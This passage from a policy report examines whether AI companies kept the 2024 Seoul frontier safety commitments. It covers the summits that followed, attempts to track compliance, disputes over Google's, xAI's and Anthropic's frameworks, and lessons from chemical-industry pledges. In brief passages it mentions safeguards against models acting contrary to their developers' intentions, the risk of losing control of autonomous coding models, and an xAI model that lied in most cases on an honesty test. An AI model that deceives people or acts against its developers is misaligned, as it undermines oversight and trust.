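Monitoring alone cannot make the high-cost company sign and comply, because keeping the promise costs it 20 and signing is worth only 15. Once *p* rises above 0.3, breaking the promise also costs more than 15, so the company doesn't sign. It would sign and comply only if the pledge were worth more to it.

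A monitor might achieve this by making a signature more credible. Without one, customers and governments can't easily tell the two companies apart, so they have reason to discount both signatures. But a monitor won't necessarily increase *B*. At Seoul the companies received much of the publicity on 21 May, before most of them had published a framework. If a company mainly wants praise on the day of the announcement, later checks add little to the value of signing.

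The low-cost company is the one with a reason to ask for a monitor, because its gain rises from 7 to 17 if checks make signatures more valuable. This fits Anthropic's requests for outside testing but doesn't explain why Anthropic did not publicly ask for a monitor at Seoul. One possibility is that monitoring has its own costs, such as exposing sensitive information. If that exposure cost every signatory 10, the low-cost company would face a total cost of 18 for a benefit of 15, and even a company that intended to comply would stay out. A monitor that demanded model weights could have had this effect, but a short confidential questionnaire probably would not have.

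The Seoul commitments also contain several promises with very different costs, which the calculation treats as one. Publishing a framework is fairly cheap and easy to check, so *p* is close to 1. Stopping development of a dangerous model could cost a company billions, and outsiders might never learn that it should have stopped. The same company could therefore keep the first promise and break the second. By METR's count, only twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025, so *L* may also be small. A monitor that only made breaches easier to detect would not change much for a company that expects to lose little when a breach becomes public.

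### Would a stricter pledge have lost signatories?

A pledge with a monitor would probably have lost some signatories, but there is no public record of a company threatening to leave over a monitoring clause. In the dispute about model weights, companies refused a specific demand but kept negotiating and later gave access in another form. Several signatories later signed an EU code of practice backed by a regulator, although Meta refused. Some companies might therefore have signed the Seoul commitments even with some form of oversight.

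Scholars of international agreements have studied the same choice between a long list of members and a demanding text. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) calls an agreement "harder" the more it binds its parties, the more precise its rules are, and the more authority it gives a third party to interpret and apply them. The Seoul commitments are soft on all three measures, especially the last. The paper argues that softer agreements are often sensible because they are quicker to negotiate and leave room to learn when the parties are uncertain. That reasoning fits AI in 2024 fairly well, although the theory is mainly about states, which worry more about losing sovereignty than trade secrets.

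George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) are more sceptical in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They measure the depth of an agreement by how much it changes what its parties would otherwise have done. High compliance with a shallow agreement proves little, and a deeper one usually needs stronger enforcement because the parties have more to gain by cheating. By this measure, the promise to publish a framework was shallow for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which already had one, and deeper for companies without one. The promise not to develop or deploy a dangerous model was potentially deep for every company.

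In the calculation above, the high-cost company that leaves because of a monitor would have broken its promise. Losing it makes the list of signatories shorter but more informative, and no safety work is lost. In practice, though, a company may sign without much intention of complying, then hire staff and write procedures that make compliance cheaper. Even a broken promise gives employees, journalists and legislators something to hold the company to.

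The effect of a refusal also depended on which company refused. Without a company well behind the frontier, the pledge would still have covered most of the models it was meant to cover. Without Zhipu.ai, the hosts would have had no Chinese signatory, a diplomatic loss even if its models were not the most dangerous. The most serious loss would have been OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These companies could publish frameworks with little extra work, but their models were also likely to be among the first to reach a dangerous threshold, so they could lose the most by keeping the promise to stop. Their existing frameworks do not prove that they would have accepted a monitor with access to their release decisions.

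The hosts could have set different levels of strictness for the sixteen companies. In a later article, *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that a group can reach deeper cooperation by starting with its most willing members and admitting others over time. Britain and South Korea could have kept the Seoul text for everyone and offered a second, monitored list to companies that wanted to show they were keeping their promises. Companies that declined would still have been signatories to the Seoul text, so the hosts could have tried this without losing any of the sixteen.

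## What did the Paris summit and its successors review?

The Seoul text set no date later than the Paris summit, so the summit was the obvious place to check whether companies had kept their promises. The French organisers announced that they would take stock of companies' voluntary commitments there, but later accounts of the summit describe no official review. The closest thing to one had taken place less than three months earlier, at a private conference near San Francisco.

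### The conference in November 2024

Britain's AI Safety Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, ran the conference on 21 and 22 November 2024. They billed it as a "Road to France" event, one of about a hundred leading up to the Paris summit. The UK government's press release, *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit* (2024), described it as a forum where companies could exchange ideas on putting the Seoul commitments into practice.

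About a hundred people could attend the conference, by invitation only. The AI Security Institute's call for submissions, *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*, lists twelve topics arranged around the commitments. Companies could present all or part of a current or draft safety framework and get comments on it, but they did not have to do so to attend.

Other topics included questions that the Seoul text had left open. One was "Who should set thresholds and why?" Another was which information companies should give to the public, to selected groups or only to governments, and what procedures could keep the sensitive parts confidential. Companies had promised six months earlier to share withheld details with "trusted actors", but the organisers were still asking how that could work.

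The institute planned to publish most of the submissions as lightly edited proceedings. The day after the announcement, someone used Britain's freedom of information law to ask how the organisers had chosen the invitees and how much public money would go on their travel. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) gave only part of this information.

The conference was the only official event before the deadline where companies met people who understood their frameworks well enough to ask hard questions. But it was closer to an academic workshop than to monitoring, because the companies decided what to show, and the call for submissions contained no common questions for them to answer and no plan for a second meeting.

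Two months later, in a GovAI blog post titled *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* (2025), Dennis, Clifford and three colleagues wanted the summit to do something similar in public. They called the November conference an "additional checkpoint" and reported that companies had shared detailed updates there. They wanted the summits to become the main global forum for tracking the Seoul commitments, with companies reporting to the other participants each time. They didn't ask for stricter commitments, since they thought locking in the existing ones might matter more with a new administration arriving in Washington.

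They also hoped that large Chinese developers such as Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance would sign. Two Chinese companies joined just before the summit, but neither was among them.

### What happened in Paris

The French promise to take stock is a single sentence on a page about trusted AI in the AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* (2025). The organisers did not attach a session or a method to it. Their programme outline lists round tables on 10 February "focused largely on solutions", a leaders' meeting the next day, a business day at a start-up campus, and a cybersecurity exercise for 250 to 300 specialists. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) gives much the same outline. Neither outline mentions a review of the companies, though outlines this general could easily omit one.

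Three accounts written after the summit indicate that its official programme did not review the companies' safety frameworks. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025), state that the programme "excluded follow-up" from the companies that had promised frameworks. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), recalls that participating organisations hastily arranged presentations on company frameworks off site, in hotels around Paris. Laura Caroli, in CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, found that many signatories had complied, but that none presented its framework at the event and they used the stage to show off new products instead.

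The RUSI piece comes from critics who wanted more attention to severe risks, so its tone calls for some caution. But Caroli's account supports its main point, and nothing in the French outlines contradicts that point.

It is less clear who was responsible. The word "excluded" suggests that France kept the subject off the programme, while Caroli's description suggests that the companies preferred to talk about something else. Both may be true. A company that had already published its framework could use its time on stage to advertise without breaking its Seoul promise. No public record shows a company asking for a slot and being turned down, or France offering one.

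The summit did give some attention to other kinds of oversight. On 10 February the EU's AI Office coordinated a panel that included an update on the EU's code of practice for AI developers, according to the European Commission's *President von der Leyen and Executive Vice-Presidents Virkkunen and Séjourné attend*. The OECD also used the summit to launch a reporting framework for a separate voluntary code drawn up by the G7, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). After the summit, companies still had no reporting template for the Seoul commitments.

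In the Paris summit's final statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, governments praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety. They wrote only one thing about the companies' promises, "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". Leaders at Seoul had also used the verb "note" nine months earlier, when there was nothing yet to check. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites a tracker of the Seoul commitments that a civil society group released after the deadline had passed.

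### Why France changed the subject

The French government planned a broader summit from the start, and it replaced "safety" in the title with "action". Safety became part of one of five tracks. The other four were public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance. Paris had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, compared with 100 people from about 30 countries at Bletchley.

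President Emmanuel Macron was open about his national aims. In his foreword to the press kit, he called AI a matter of "sovereignty and strategic independence" and wrote that France needed to support its own talent and businesses. Four of the kit's 25 pages cover France's strengths as a place to build AI, including a full page on its low-carbon electricity. Macron made the same pitch on stage on the first day, contrasting Donald Trump's "drill, baby, drill" with "plug, baby, plug". By the end of the summit, according to CSIS, France had announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments.

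A public review would have fitted awkwardly with France's effort to attract AI companies. In the press kit, the organisers named nine of the sixteen original Seoul signatories, or firms in the same group, as investors in France, as owners of research labs or offices there, or, in Mistral's case, as a national champion. France therefore had little reason to ask these companies in front of a thousand guests why a framework was late or vague. This is an inference from France's interests, and no French official has given it as a reason.

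The French made a serious argument for the wider agenda. They pointed out that only seven countries took part in all the major international AI initiatives, while 119 took part in none. Many of those 119 will have to live with systems built elsewhere, and a summit limited to severe risks from a handful of companies offers them little. The organisers consulted widely before the event and heard that people did not want to be "passive consumers" of AI. Maddyness' *Everything you need to know about the AI Action Summit* (2025) reported that the Élysée also wanted to avoid "just a conversation between the US and China".

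The Paris summit's breadth also brought in China, which signed there after not signing the governments' texts at Seoul. The Chinese government, home to three of the twenty companies, has therefore now at least acknowledged the Seoul commitments in writing.

Despite the wide agenda, the two-day summit had room for an hour on the Seoul commitments, and the organisers had suggested they would make time for it. In the governance chapter of the AI Action Summit press kit, they also complained that AI companies face strict commitments on paper but loose accountability in practice, because of "the lack of competent control institutions". They did not propose to create such an institution, preferring to coordinate existing initiatives, such as the Global Partnership on AI, and seek consensus among all the parties.

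### The governments' own unfinished promise

The Paris summit was a deadline for ministers as well as for the companies. Ministers had planned to work on shared risk thresholds before the summit, which would have given outsiders a standard for judging the thresholds that each company set for itself.

The governments seem to have let this promise lapse. Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft of the Paris statement dated 30 January and reported that the draft neither followed up on countries' earlier commitments nor included a plan to do so later. The final statement did neither, judging by the concrete actions Caroli picked out, which were a platform for public interest AI, more work on AI's environmental impact, and a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs.

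Nine months may have been too short for governments to agree on the thresholds. The questions at the November conference suggest that specialists had not settled who should set them, or whether they should depend only on what a model can do. Governments could still have published a progress report or a new date. They did neither, which left them in a weak position to criticise a company for missing the same deadline.

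### Britain and the United States refuse to sign

Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the Paris statement, but Britain and the United States did not. A British spokesperson said the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on harder questions of national security. Campos and Touzet read this as a sign that Britain might be willing to defend what it had begun at Bletchley. That reading is generous, since the spokesperson mentioned neither the Seoul commitments nor the missing review.

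The American reasons are known mainly from press reports and speculation. CSIS describes objections to the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and to its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in the Times that American officials had insisted on leaving out existential risk, environmental impact and the United Nations. Vice President JD Vance told the summit, "I am not here to talk about AI safety," and then attacked countries that wanted burdensome regulation.

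Eleven of the twenty signatories are based in the United States, so a French review would have meant questioning mostly American companies in front of an American vice president who had come to argue against regulating them. Even a host more interested in the Seoul commitments might have hesitated to hold one.

### New promises in New Delhi

The next summit, held in India in February 2026, also produced a set of company promises. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian technology minister, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February in a speech of under four minutes. A transcript of the speech accompanies Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026).

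Vaishnaw introduced "two significant commitments" and then counted to four, but the last three were versions of the same one. In substance, the companies promised to:

- share anonymised and aggregated information about how people use AI, to help governments make policy on jobs, skills and economic change;
- improve tests of how well AI systems work in different languages and settings, especially in the Global South.

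Vaishnaw described the participants as leading frontier AI companies and Indian developers such as Sarvam. He then called twelve people to the stage by first name only. The first three, Sundar, Sam and Dario, were evidently Sundar Pichai of Google, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who all attended the summit. At least three Seoul signatories therefore made new commitments in New Delhi. Vaishnaw did not mention the commitments they had made in Seoul.

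The usage data could help governments learn which jobs AI is changing, because few sources are better than the companies that run the systems. This promise at least involves giving information to someone outside the company. But Vaishnaw did not say who would receive the data or how often, and he announced no deadline for either promise and no follow-up at the next summit. On oversight, the New Delhi commitments as he presented them were weaker than the Seoul text, which at least set a deadline.

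They also concern different risks. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), by the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls them a "retreat" from Seoul, with much less attention to severe risks. The leaders' declaration in New Delhi did not mention frontier AI. IAPS itself noted that several companies had still not published the frameworks they promised at Seoul, but it describes no session at which anyone raised this with them.

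The event still covered safety. Yoshua Bengio presented the latest International AI Safety Report, which discusses thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments of the kind companies made at Seoul. Speakers from Microsoft and Google DeepMind also took part in an official session on monitoring the effects of AI agents. But these sessions dealt with the science and future practice, and reviewing past promises would have needed a separate agenda item.

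The United States did sign this time, along with 91 countries and international organisations. The Brookings writers, who attended, suggest that Washington may accept cooperation that is voluntary and non-binding. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Washington might still accept a light reporting exercise, but probably not an international monitor with any authority.

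### Who is keeping track now?

In a briefing of 15 July 2026, Velasco and colleagues found that the summit series still depended on informal structures, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat. Eighteen months earlier, they had urged governments to replace the "improvised sequence of summits" with something more formal. Planning had improved, since governments had named hosts through 2028, but naming hosts does not make anyone responsible for tracking what companies promised an earlier host.

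The briefing renews the case for a more durable secretariat and for two tracks of participation, so that a large public summit doesn't crowd out sustained work on the most advanced models. Campos and Touzet had also favoured two tracks after Paris. Ó hÉigeartaigh disagreed. He thought it would be a mistake to steer the summits back towards Bletchley's goals, because mixing severe risks with issues that are better understood separately would weaken the results for both. He wanted a dedicated process for safety and security, built around technical experts. Paris and New Delhi give his worry some support, since the host's other priorities displaced the Seoul commitments at both summits. But only the summits have regularly brought the companies together with both the American and Chinese governments.

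Partnership on AI, a non-profit with more than 150 partner organisations, promised after the New Delhi summit to track progress on past and future summit commitments. It wrote in *Building Momentum* (2026) that people must be able to state what was agreed at each summit, "and exactly where we stand on implementation".

On 6 July 2026, Partnership on AI (2026) announced a Global AI Progress Hub that "will begin to track" actions arising from international summits. The hub has not yet published any results, and the public will not have access until spring 2027, about two years after the Paris deadline. Its design also differs from the original promise. *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (Partnership on AI, 2026) describes the hub as a place where organisations share their own actions and progress. It therefore relies on self-reporting, and a company that has done nothing can presumably leave its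 entry blank.

An independent annual report is supposed to make up for this by assessing whether those actions produce results. It could become a check on the signatories if it names those that have not kept their commitments and tests the claims of the others. The announcement describes a broad survey of responsible AI and does not make clear whether the report will assess each company against the Seoul commitments.

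The next summit is in Geneva in 2027. Partnership on AI has organised regular calls since spring 2026 to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts, and in July its members heard Swiss governance described as participatory and "deliberately unhurried". Point Zero Forum's *From Bletchley to Geneva*, written by the organisers of a panel at a finance and technology conference, says Geneva could be where summit declarations "finally become durable governance frameworks". That hope comes from outside the Swiss government and includes no plan for reviewing what the companies promised at Seoul.

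## How well have reputation and peer pressure worked?

Neither the Paris summit nor the New Delhi summit held an official review, so the pressure on companies to keep their Seoul promises has come from journalists, campaigners, members of parliament and a few employees of rival companies. This pressure has worked best on the promise that was easiest to keep, publishing a safety framework. There is much less evidence that it has made a company delay a release or keep a rule that had become burdensome.

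### What it takes for a broken promise to hurt

Breaking a promise harms a company only if four conditions are met. Outsiders have to see what the company did. They have to be able to trace the breach to that company and to a particular promise. Someone who matters to the company, such as a customer, investor, legislator or employee, has to notice. And that person has to respond in a way that harms the company.

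If each of the first three happens 60% of the time once the ones before it have happened, the company faces a possible cost only about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). That is close to the *p* of 0.2 at which the high-cost company in the earlier calculation signed and broke its promise.

The exception for commercial secrets and the lack of reporting dates make breaches hard to detect. Companies affirmed a practice of publicly reporting what their models can and cannot do, but a report published a month after the model's release still complies with the text.

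It is hard to show that a company has broken the commitments, because they cover only "frontier AI", which AGORA's copy of the text defines as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company can release a strong model without a safety report and argue that the commitments don't apply to it. OpenAI made this kind of argument in 2025 when it declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). It said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks.

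The companies' own frameworks leave similar room for dispute. In February 2026 OpenAI rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cyber capability. Critics said OpenAI's framework required a model with this rating to have safeguards against acting contrary to its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Two outside analysts, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, found no ambiguity in the passage. Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model ships.

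Because the commitments have no monitor and no penalty, noticing a breach depends on who happens to be watching, and any consequence depends on what they choose to do. Customers could leave, staff could resign, legislators could pass a law, and a court or consumer regulator might act on a false public promise.

### How many frameworks appeared

Soon after the Paris deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed eleven signatories with a published framework, though xAI's was a draft. Seven others had published nothing. METR put IBM and Samsung in neither group, because IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung's document concerned AI that runs on its devices. The list included only companies with a framework for evaluating and managing severe risks, and METR stressed that listing a document did not mean endorsing it.

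METR counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025 and still counted twelve that December, when Nvidia was on the list and xAI had replaced its draft. So nearly all the frameworks appeared before the deadline or within weeks of it.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the other eight signatories, including all three Chinese ones, have failed to honour their commitment. Its numbers match METR's, so this is probably not a separate count. But it is a harsher reading than METR's, since the eight must include IBM and Samsung.

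The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, graded the quality of the frameworks nine days after the deadline. It covered only the original sixteen signatories and found that ten had fallen short on at least one part of the promise. Meta was among the ten, although METR counted Meta's framework as published.

| Who counted, and when | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR, soon after the Paris deadline | A published framework for severe risks, drafts included | 11 of 20 |
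| The Midas Project, 19 February 2025 | Fulfilling every part of the promise | 10 of 16 fell short; six graded F; best grade B- (Anthropic) |
| METR, December 2025 | A published framework for severe risks | 12 of 20 |
| Zhang and colleagues, June 2026 | A published framework | 8 of 20 without one |

According to METR's December report, nine of the twelve frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine state when the company would halt a release, and eight state when it would halt development. Only six companies' frameworks do all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The Seoul text allows other kinds of threshold, so this is not an exact test of compliance. Still, these are the promises that could hurt a company most, and fewer than a third of the signatories had put all three in writing.

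### Scores for the White House pledges

A study of an earlier American pledge shows in more detail how companies treat promises that nobody monitors. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. Ten of these sixteen companies also signed the Seoul commitments, whose list of good practices covers the same eight topics in the same order, from red-teaming to reporting what a model can do.

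*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. The team searched for documents that each company had published by the end of 2024. Two members scored every indicator separately and agreed 75.6% of the time. The whole team then settled the disagreements, many of which arose because the commitments were vague.

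The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, ahead of Anthropic (80%) and Google (76.7%), and Apple came last with 13.3%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for that commitment as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results section. The individual company scores support 17%. Three companies met two of the three indicators, and the other two that scored above zero can have met only one each, which makes 8 points out of a possible 48.

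These scores measure what companies disclosed, because a company got a point only if its own documents showed that it had done something. A company that guards its weights carefully but publishes nothing about it scores zero, the same as one that leaves them unprotected. Some secrecy about security is sensible, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. The 17% is therefore not evidence that companies neglect security, though if they did, the public would have little proof to hold against them.

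The method can also overstate how well companies did. They averaged 92.2% on marking AI-generated audio and images, largely because half of them made no such models and got full marks automatically. Wang and colleagues also credited useful steps even when a company was doing something else that undermined those steps. Meta, for example, got its point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

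The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on meeting such pledges, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. This gap is consistent with peer pressure, but the members include the leading developers, which had more reason to write safety documents anyway. Two of the members, Amazon and Meta, had belonged for only seven months when the scoring period ended.

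### Google and the missing safety report

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, as an "experimental" model that anyone could use for free. According to TIME, Tulsee Doshi, a senior product director, defended the lack of a report on 3 April by pointing to the experimental label. She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card, where it usually reports them, when the model was ready for full launch. Fortune (2025) then asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, and Google did not answer.

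Google published the model card 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April it added a 17-page document with detailed results. The document reported "significant" improvement in the model's abilities in areas such as hacking, though Google judged them not yet dangerous. It mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

In late August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments, in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. They wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers and the dates of their tests. A Google spokesperson replied that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those made at Seoul.

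In *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, the campaign group PauseAI accused Google of violating the spirit of commitment I, under which companies assess risks before deployment, and of explicitly violating commitment VIII by not saying whether governments had taken part in testing. The complaint about commitment VIII is stronger, because a company that gives its model to a government institute without disclosing it has not explained how outsiders were involved. But the commitment has no deadline and doesn't require a separate explanation for each model, so Google had some room to deny a breach.

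Pressure did produce new information. Google told TIME that it had given the model to the UK AI Security Institute only after the public release, and that its other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The public learned the names of some testers five months late. Pressure is less clearly responsible for the model card, since Google had said in early April that it would publish one.

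Google left it unclear when a report is due. In February 2026 it upgraded the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When asked about new risk evaluations, Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had run further tests. A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher, who writes for The Midas Project, suspects that Deep Think users had been using this newer model all along.

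Like Google, OpenAI had published a report late, taking 22 days to release one for its Deep Research tool. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group focused on Google because it was nearby, as DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A company's chance of facing pressure from campaigners therefore depends partly on where it is.

### xAI's late framework

The Midas Project had more success with xAI, at least on publication. In February 2025 the company issued a draft framework that Gallagher described as largely placeholders. It set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version and missed it. The Midas Project drew attention to the missed deadline, and technology writers reported it, including Çelebi (2025) in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*.

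In July xAI launched Grok 4 without a safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). This time staff at two other signatories objected. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, noted that labs such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta usually publish safety evaluations of their models. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless", according to Futurism.

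xAI (2025) published a full framework on 20 August, six months after the Paris deadline. The order of events fits the idea that criticism helped, but xAI had already promised a final version, and there is no public account of why it appeared when it did.

The new framework set an unusually clear limit by saying xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. About a week later, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company answered that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater for models that carry out tasks on their own, as coding models do. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just inside the limit.

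Publishing a number made it easy for outsiders to spot a possible breach by xAI, but the company could still decide which models the number covered. WIRED reports that several groups, including The Midas Project, have since written a letter arguing that xAI's poor safety record could affect how investors see SpaceX, which had bought xAI and was preparing to list its shares. Investors can affect xAI far more directly than a watchdog's grades can, but only if they think a poor safety record lowers the value of their shares.

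xAI revised its framework again on 30 December 2025. In the new version, xAI declares that it complies with a California law on AI transparency that took effect two days later, so the law is a more likely reason for that revision than the criticism.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if a model became too dangerous for the company's existing safeguards. It removed that promise in version 3.0, published in February 2026. METR's policy director called the change "more evidence that society is not prepared" for catastrophic risks from AI. He also feared that without clear thresholds, risk could rise so gradually that nobody would see a moment to stop.

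Two senior people at Anthropic explained the decision. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting otherwise could force a commercially devastating slowdown. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

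Anthropic had published the old and new versions, so anyone could see what it had removed. The change was quickly noticed, and METR, whose opinion should matter to a company with Anthropic's reputation for safety, objected publicly. Anthropic evidently still judged that it would lose more by keeping the pledge than by dropping it. METR's *Published company policies* lists four further versions since then, but there is no report that criticism brought the pledge back.

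It is not clear that Anthropic broke its Seoul promise. A policy without a pledge to pause fits badly with commitment IV, the promise not to build or release a model that is too dangerous. But the clause that lets companies' approaches evolve refers to "paragraphs I-VIII", so, read literally, it covers the commitments themselves, including commitment IV.

Karnofsky's account also reveals a weakness in the pledge that monitoring release decisions alone would not fix. The company tested its own models and would have had to stop work if it found one dangerous. Stronger outside pressure to honour the pledge would have made such a finding even more damaging to the company, giving staff more reason to decide that a model was safe. Someone independent would also have to check the tests.

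### Why signatories rarely criticise one another

The comments by Barak and Marks are the clearest public criticism of one signatory by people at another. Both spoke as individual researchers, and they objected to a missing safety report. No company is known to have formally accused another of breaking the Seoul commitments.

Signatories have stayed silent about each other's broken promises, although in theory those that keep their promises should want to protect the value of their signature. This may be because a company that accuses a rival invites journalists to look at its own record, and several signatories had late or missing reports in 2025. No company has given this as a reason.

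Kaplan's explanation suggests that competition puts a stronger pressure on companies, in the opposite direction. A rival that releases models faster because it has fewer safeguards can win customers and investors. The careful company may suffer a little if the rival discredits a shared pledge, but much more if it falls behind. Many competitors published frameworks similar to Anthropic's, but Anthropic still cited their pace when it dropped the most burdensome part of its own.

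### Would the companies have published anyway?

The best evidence that informal pressure worked is the growth in the number of frameworks, from three in METR's first report in August 2024 to twelve in March 2025. xAI in particular was probably responding to the deadline, since it published a draft full of placeholders that same month.

A published framework can also help a company's safety staff by giving them a rule to cite when they argue over a release date. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a threshold for dangerous capabilities, so it turned on the stronger protections that its policy required. This shows a company acting on its own framework, but Anthropic had adopted the policy eight months before Seoul. There is little evidence from other companies. Wang and colleagues found that only Google and Inflection AI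 had published enough to show that they had empowered their trust and safety teams, though the study again counted a lack of published information as failure.

Some companies would have published a framework without the Seoul commitments. Three of the twelve companies with frameworks already had one before the summit, so the commitments can account for at most nine. Even nine is probably too high, because Magic AI probably wrote its policy before it signed. It joined only three days before the deadline and was on METR's list soon afterwards.

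Chinese developers allow a rough comparison between signing and not signing. None of the three Chinese companies that signed has published a framework, whereas the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit that did not sign, published a detailed one in July 2025 with the social enterprise Concordia AI. Zhang and colleagues also describe a separate Chinese pledge from December 2024, which seventeen companies signed through a state-backed industry alliance. Chinese developers may care more about what their own government expects than about a promise made to Britain and South Korea.

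Wang and colleagues propose a more direct way to find out what a pledge changes. Six months after signing, each company would report publicly what it had done on each commitment and whether the pledge had changed its behaviour. The Seoul signatories did not promise to publish such a report.

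## What do voluntary pledges in other industries show?

The Seoul commitments are too recent for anyone to have measured their effect on safety, but companies in other industries have made similar promises for decades. Responsible Care, an American chemical industry programme, and the UN Global Compact, a pledge open to all kinds of companies, both began without outside checks. On the promises that cost the most to keep, researchers have mostly found that members did no better than other companies, and sometimes worse. Clothing brands buying from Bangladesh and American nuclear operators accepted inspections with consequences, and their records look better, though fair comparisons are harder to find. The European Union's code on disinformation started as a loose pledge and gained reporting templates and a legal role within seven years.

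### Responsible Care: members' pollution fell no faster

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies, so the whole industry's reputation suffered. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. At the end of the decade, the main American chemical trade association responded with a code called Responsible Care and required its members to adopt it. Jennifer Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found them only in industries that people considered untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking in self-control.

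Responsible Care had ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what companies had to organise but not what they had to achieve. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but it could choose by how much, and it could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each year it assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but after ten years it had not expelled anyone.

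The Seoul commitments have a similar design, in which each company writes its own safety framework and sets its own thresholds. The chemical industry is easier to study, however, because since 1987 American law has required factories to report their emissions of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whether or not their owners belong to a voluntary programme. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used these reports to compare members with non-members. The data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of those firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

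Adding up pounds of emissions would have been misleading, because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others. King and Lenox therefore weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the size of spill that triggers an emergency report. For arsenic it is one pound and for isopropyl alcohol it is 5,000, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry:

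*relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions*

A facility with a positive score was dirtier than others of its size and type. King and Lenox averaged the scores across each firm's facilities, giving larger ones more weight, and measured how much the firm's score fell from one year to the next. Finally, they estimated whether membership predicted a faster fall:

*improvement = effect of the firm's other characteristics + δ × membership + error*

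Membership is 1 for members and 0 for non-members, and the other characteristics include size and starting level of pollution. If Responsible Care worked as promised, δ should be positive. King and Lenox found it was negative, meaning members improved more slowly than comparable non-members.

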